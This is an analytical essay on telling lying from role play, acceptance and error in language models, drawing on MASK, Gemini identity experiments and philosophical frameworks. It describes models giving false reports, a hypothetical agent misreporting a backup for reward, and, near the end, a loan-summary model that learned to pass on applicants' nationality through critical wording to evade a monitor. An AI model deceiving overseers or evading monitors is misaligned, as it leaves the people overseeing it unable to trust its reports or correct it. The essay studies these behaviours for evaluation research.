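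Scores of this kind depend on how evaluators interpret the contradictions. Suppose a model contradicts its apparent belief in 30 of 100 items. If evaluators count every contradiction as a lie, the model's lying rate is 30%. If they count 20 of them as lines in a role, the rate is 10% for the same transcripts. This matters in practice because xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework.

### A new belief or a new role

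Gemini's answer to the president reads like fiction. It describes the agent snapping to attention and puts stage directions between the lines of speech. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. They asked several Google models whether each MASK prompt was likely to occur in real use. All except Gemma found most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from actual users. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It often answered "AI researcher" or "AI safety researcher" for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones.

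Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions themselves may have raised the doubt. A model that calls a scenario unrealistic when asked might not have registered that it was unrealistic while answering the president.

In another experiment, the prompt seems to have changed what the model believed. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini normally gives its real identity, so a tester might count "I am Qwen" as a lie. But the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim under ordinary questioning, though convincing evidence that it could not be Qwen sometimes worked. By contrast, models in MASK scenarios almost always gave their real identity when the researchers told them they could stop role-playing.

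Smith and colleagues think Gemini was doing more than obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect as "You are Qwen". This is not conclusive, since "You are Qwen" contains no hint that the identity is temporary, so an obedient model might keep it up for longer. The response to evidence is better support for a change of belief, because proof that a role is fictional gives someone playing it no reason to stop.

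A false answer can also be a clumsy refusal. In a test that Kretschmar and colleagues designed, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to tell him so, but Gemma may have been trying to deceive him and been unable to suppress the explanation.

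Such cases are hard to interpret because we usually work out beliefs from actions and desires together. If a hungry dog walks past a cupboard full of food, it probably does not know the food is there. With a language model, researchers are unsure about the desires as well as the beliefs, and in an ordinary chat the model's only actions are further statements. If a model says one thing in a neutral conversation and the opposite under pressure, it may do nothing else that shows which statement to count as its belief.

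Agents' actions offer better evidence. If the file agent tells the manager that the backup finished, but keeps the older copy and schedules another attempt, its actions suggest that it took the backup to have failed. But a cautious agent might keep the older copy anyway, so the evaluator should check what it does after a backup that succeeded.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking for a belief inside the network cannot be enough to avoid these problems. Researchers usually list what beliefs do and check whether some internal state does those things. But a state that the model only accepts as a premise could pass the same checks, because it too could affect the model's output, appear across many subjects and be fairly coherent.

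To distinguish belief from acceptance, researchers need to vary the practical stakes separately from the evidence. The file agent might treat the backup as failed when asked to delete the older copy, because a mistake could lose data, but as successful when writing a routine summary. If the log is the same both times, this looks more like acceptance than belief. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones would not normally reveal the difference.

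Friedman and Duede recommend first studying behaviour in varied conditions, then looking for the mechanisms behind it. Researchers can vary a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation is available to it.

They compare this approach with research on weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to locate objects in the dark. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish catch prey, the scientists learned that whole-body signals are mainly communication and that prey produce narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

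Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many pressing questions this way while mostly setting aside whether models have mental states. But their objection to probes depends on the difference between belief and acceptance, so it is a stronger argument about how to identify a model's attitude than about whether to name it. Behavioural tests can also be unreliable, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

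### The costs of human-like description

In 1985, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained about human-like descriptions of computers, and in 2022 Shanahan warned against applying words such as "knows" and "believes" too freely to language models. These descriptions have since become more common. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) examined the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers. They used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of words such as "system" or "model". Among papers about language models, the share of abstracts with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" was rated the better fit rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024.

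This evidence of how researchers write doesn't show that they are mistaken. Ibrahim and Cheng's more important claim is that assuming models are human-like limits the explanations and remedies researchers consider. For example, researchers who think of flattery as a weakness of character may try prompts that encourage the model to be independent, when they might do better to study how its replies depend on the wording of the user's message.

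Ibrahim and Cheng see two risks in research on deception. Researchers may attribute an intention to deceive when the behaviour has another explanation, and they may treat what one instance did in one context as a lasting trait of the model. When developers train a model to express human-like feelings, evaluators may also take signs of discomfort as evidence of what is going on inside it, though those signs may be only a product of the training.

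Ibrahim and Cheng suggest instead describing deceptive behaviour as role play and investigating the training data, the fine-tuning and the effects of reinforcement learning. These investigations are useful, but evaluators can carry them out and still diagnose lying. If the file agent gives false reports because reassuring reports earned higher rewards, developers should change the rewards, whether or not they call the reports lies. "Role play" is also a term from human life. Ibrahim and Cheng accept this, and say they want researchers to use both human-like and other descriptions. Their argument supports checking each diagnosis against alternatives, including ones that mention no attitude, more than it supports a ban on the word "belief".

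### Quasi-belief, belief* and degrees of belief

Some philosophers have looked for terms that let people describe models without first deciding whether the models have minds. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if observers can interpret its behaviour as belief. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a new term. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can therefore use it too, since it leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief.

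If the file agent quasi-believes that the backup finished, the manager can expect it to treat the older copy as unnecessary. But the term "quasi-belief" does not help her decide whether to interpret the agent's statement as a belief or as part of an exercise. People also interpret one another as pretending, so we could define "quasi-imagining" in the same way, but we would still need a test to choose between the two interpretations.

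Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, the early therapist program, might count as quasi-desiring to know more about its users, even though the difference between ELIZA and a language model does not seem to be one of degree. Congdon thinks philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Evaluators can often manage without that decision, but ELIZA raises a more practical problem for them, because a label that applies to both systems is little help in predicting what either will do next.

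Schwitzgebel's belief* has more explicit conditions. One is that the model keeps to the claim unless it receives evidence against it, which excludes most role play and supposition. Suppose the agent stops saying that the backup finished as soon as the manager says "end of exercise". The manager has given it no evidence about the backup, so an agent with the belief* should have kept making the claim.

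A model that fails the conditions for belief* need not be imagining anything. Schwitzgebel reports that ChatGPT 4.5, when asked whether waffles are better than eggs, sometimes preferred one, sometimes the other, and sometimes would not choose. It seems to have no belief* on the subject, but this looks like instability rather than pretence. Testing for belief* can therefore distinguish belief-like behaviour from its absence, but cannot identify what is there instead.

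A thorough liar is a harder case because Schwitzgebel's conditions for language models concern the text they produce. An agent that told the same lie in every conversation, and wrote everything else to fit, could apparently have a belief* in its own lie. He allows for further conditions, and for robots he also considers what they do. In his view, attributions need only be good enough for their purpose. Text alone might be good enough for predicting a chatbot's next answer, but not for auditing its honesty.

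Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues for treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions. He separates "shallow" concepts such as belief, which we apply mainly because of how a system behaves, from "deep" ones such as nausea, which depend on particular mechanisms that a machine may lack. He then adopts Andy Egan's idea that attitudes can be more or less like belief, or like imagining, in many separate ways, such as how far they respond to evidence, how many inferences they support and how much emotion they carry.

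This approach can be better than the other two at separating belief from imagining, because it records *how* a state resembles each. A claim that guides the file agent's actions and changes when the log does has a profile close to that of belief. A line in a training exercise might support as many inferences within the exercise but have no effect on the real files.

Profiles can still mislead when a model alternates between two states. If an agent relies on a claim in half of its tasks and rejects it in the other half, an average would place it midway between believing the claim and not believing it. Evaluators should therefore keep the results for each setting separate. They also need a way to decide how much each dimension matters. Emotion, for example, seems irrelevant to whether the agent lied about the backup.

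Shevlin also doubts that role play can explain everything a model does. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor really intends to portray anger. If there are no such intentions behind a chatbot's character, it is unclear why attributing beliefs and goals to the character predicts its behaviour so well. Training on human writing might be enough to explain this for early models that drifted between voices, but Shevlin finds that explanation less convincing for assistants that have a stable personality, search the web and use what they find. If he is right, evaluators who call a false statement role play may still have to attribute attitudes to whatever is playing the role.

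*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a similarly moderate view. It argues that people's habit of attributing beliefs to models gives us some reason to think the models have them, though other evidence can override it. This applies only if belief doesn't require anything as demanding as consciousness. But people also routinely say that someone is joking, pretending or assuming something for the sake of argument. Everyday practice therefore supports attributing some attitude to a model more clearly than it supports choosing belief over the alternatives in a disputed case.

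### Measuring behaviour without naming attitudes

Perhaps evaluators could leave out the names and report only what they measure. For the file agent, they might ask:

- *Persistence:* does it repeat the claim in a new conversation when it has the same log?
- *Spread:* does it also tell the finance team that yesterday's invoices are safe?
- *Guidance of action:* does it delete the older copy?
- *Response to evidence:* does it withdraw the claim when someone shows it the error message?

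These questions distinguish the simplest versions of the four diagnoses. A mistaken agent would probably do all four things. If the agent is role-playing or supposing, the claim should stop affecting its work when the exercise or the planning ends. A lying agent might tell everyone that the backup finished and still keep the older copy.

In many evaluations, the question is about behaviour, so measuring the behaviour is enough. A company that wants to know whether it can trust an agent's reports can count the false ones. Developers who have implanted a false claim for an experiment can check whether it affects related tasks, and testers can check whether events in a story influence a later booking. Developers can also measure and reduce flattery without deciding whether the model believes its compliments.

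However, no single measurement can replace a diagnosis. A belief about the weather may last only an hour, while a role can last a whole conversation. People sometimes hold on to beliefs despite strong evidence, and an agent may act on a premise it accepts without believing. Combined results are more informative, but to interpret them, evaluators need some idea of what results to expect from each attitude.

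The proposal works least well for strategic deception. An agent that lied about the backup could delete the older copy to make its story convincing and then, when shown the error, apologise for misreading the log. Its results would match those of a mistaken agent. To tell the two apart, evaluators would have to vary something else, such as whether the manager can see the log or whether a false report would benefit the agent.

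Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Continuing to whine when the owner is clearly sceptical suggests a learned habit. The owner's scepticism is as measurable as anything on the list above, but nobody would think to vary it without the hypothesis that the dog is acting on what its owner believes.

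Attitude names also help evaluators predict behaviour that they have not yet tested. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted capable models' decisions from an estimated degree of belief, which supports this use. Without a hypothesis about the model's attitude, evaluators have no clear reason to expect a score for persistence in one task to predict behaviour in a different task. The prediction may fail, as it would for the inconsistent model trained on a false law of gravity. Evaluators should therefore treat the name as a hypothesis and report the measurements alongside it.

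Some rules also make the verdict depend on the model's attitude. If a contract penalises deliberate deceit more heavily than error, a table of measurements is not enough to determine which penalty applies. Shevlin suggests settling such questions by consistent standards of interpretation that follow stable patterns of behaviour, rather than waiting for a theory of what minds are. A court might take this approach without deciding whether the agent has beliefs in the full sense, but it would still need to distinguish deceit from error.

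Whether evaluators need to name a model's attitude can depend on the question they are asking, as shown by an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues that Smith and colleagues discuss. A model summarised loan applications, and another instance of the model used each summary to decide on the loan. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that explicitly mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch.

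An auditor who wants to know whether the system discriminates can give it pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the decisions. She does not need to know whether the model intended to fool the monitor. But someone who has to predict whether the model would evade a different monitor needs to know whether it was planning to hide information or had only learned to write critically about certain groups. To find out, he could tell the model, without training it further, that the monitor now looks for unfairly critical language, and see whether it switches to another way of passing on the applicant's nationality. A switch would be evidence of planning, but if the critical language continued unchanged, a learned habit would be the more likely explanation.
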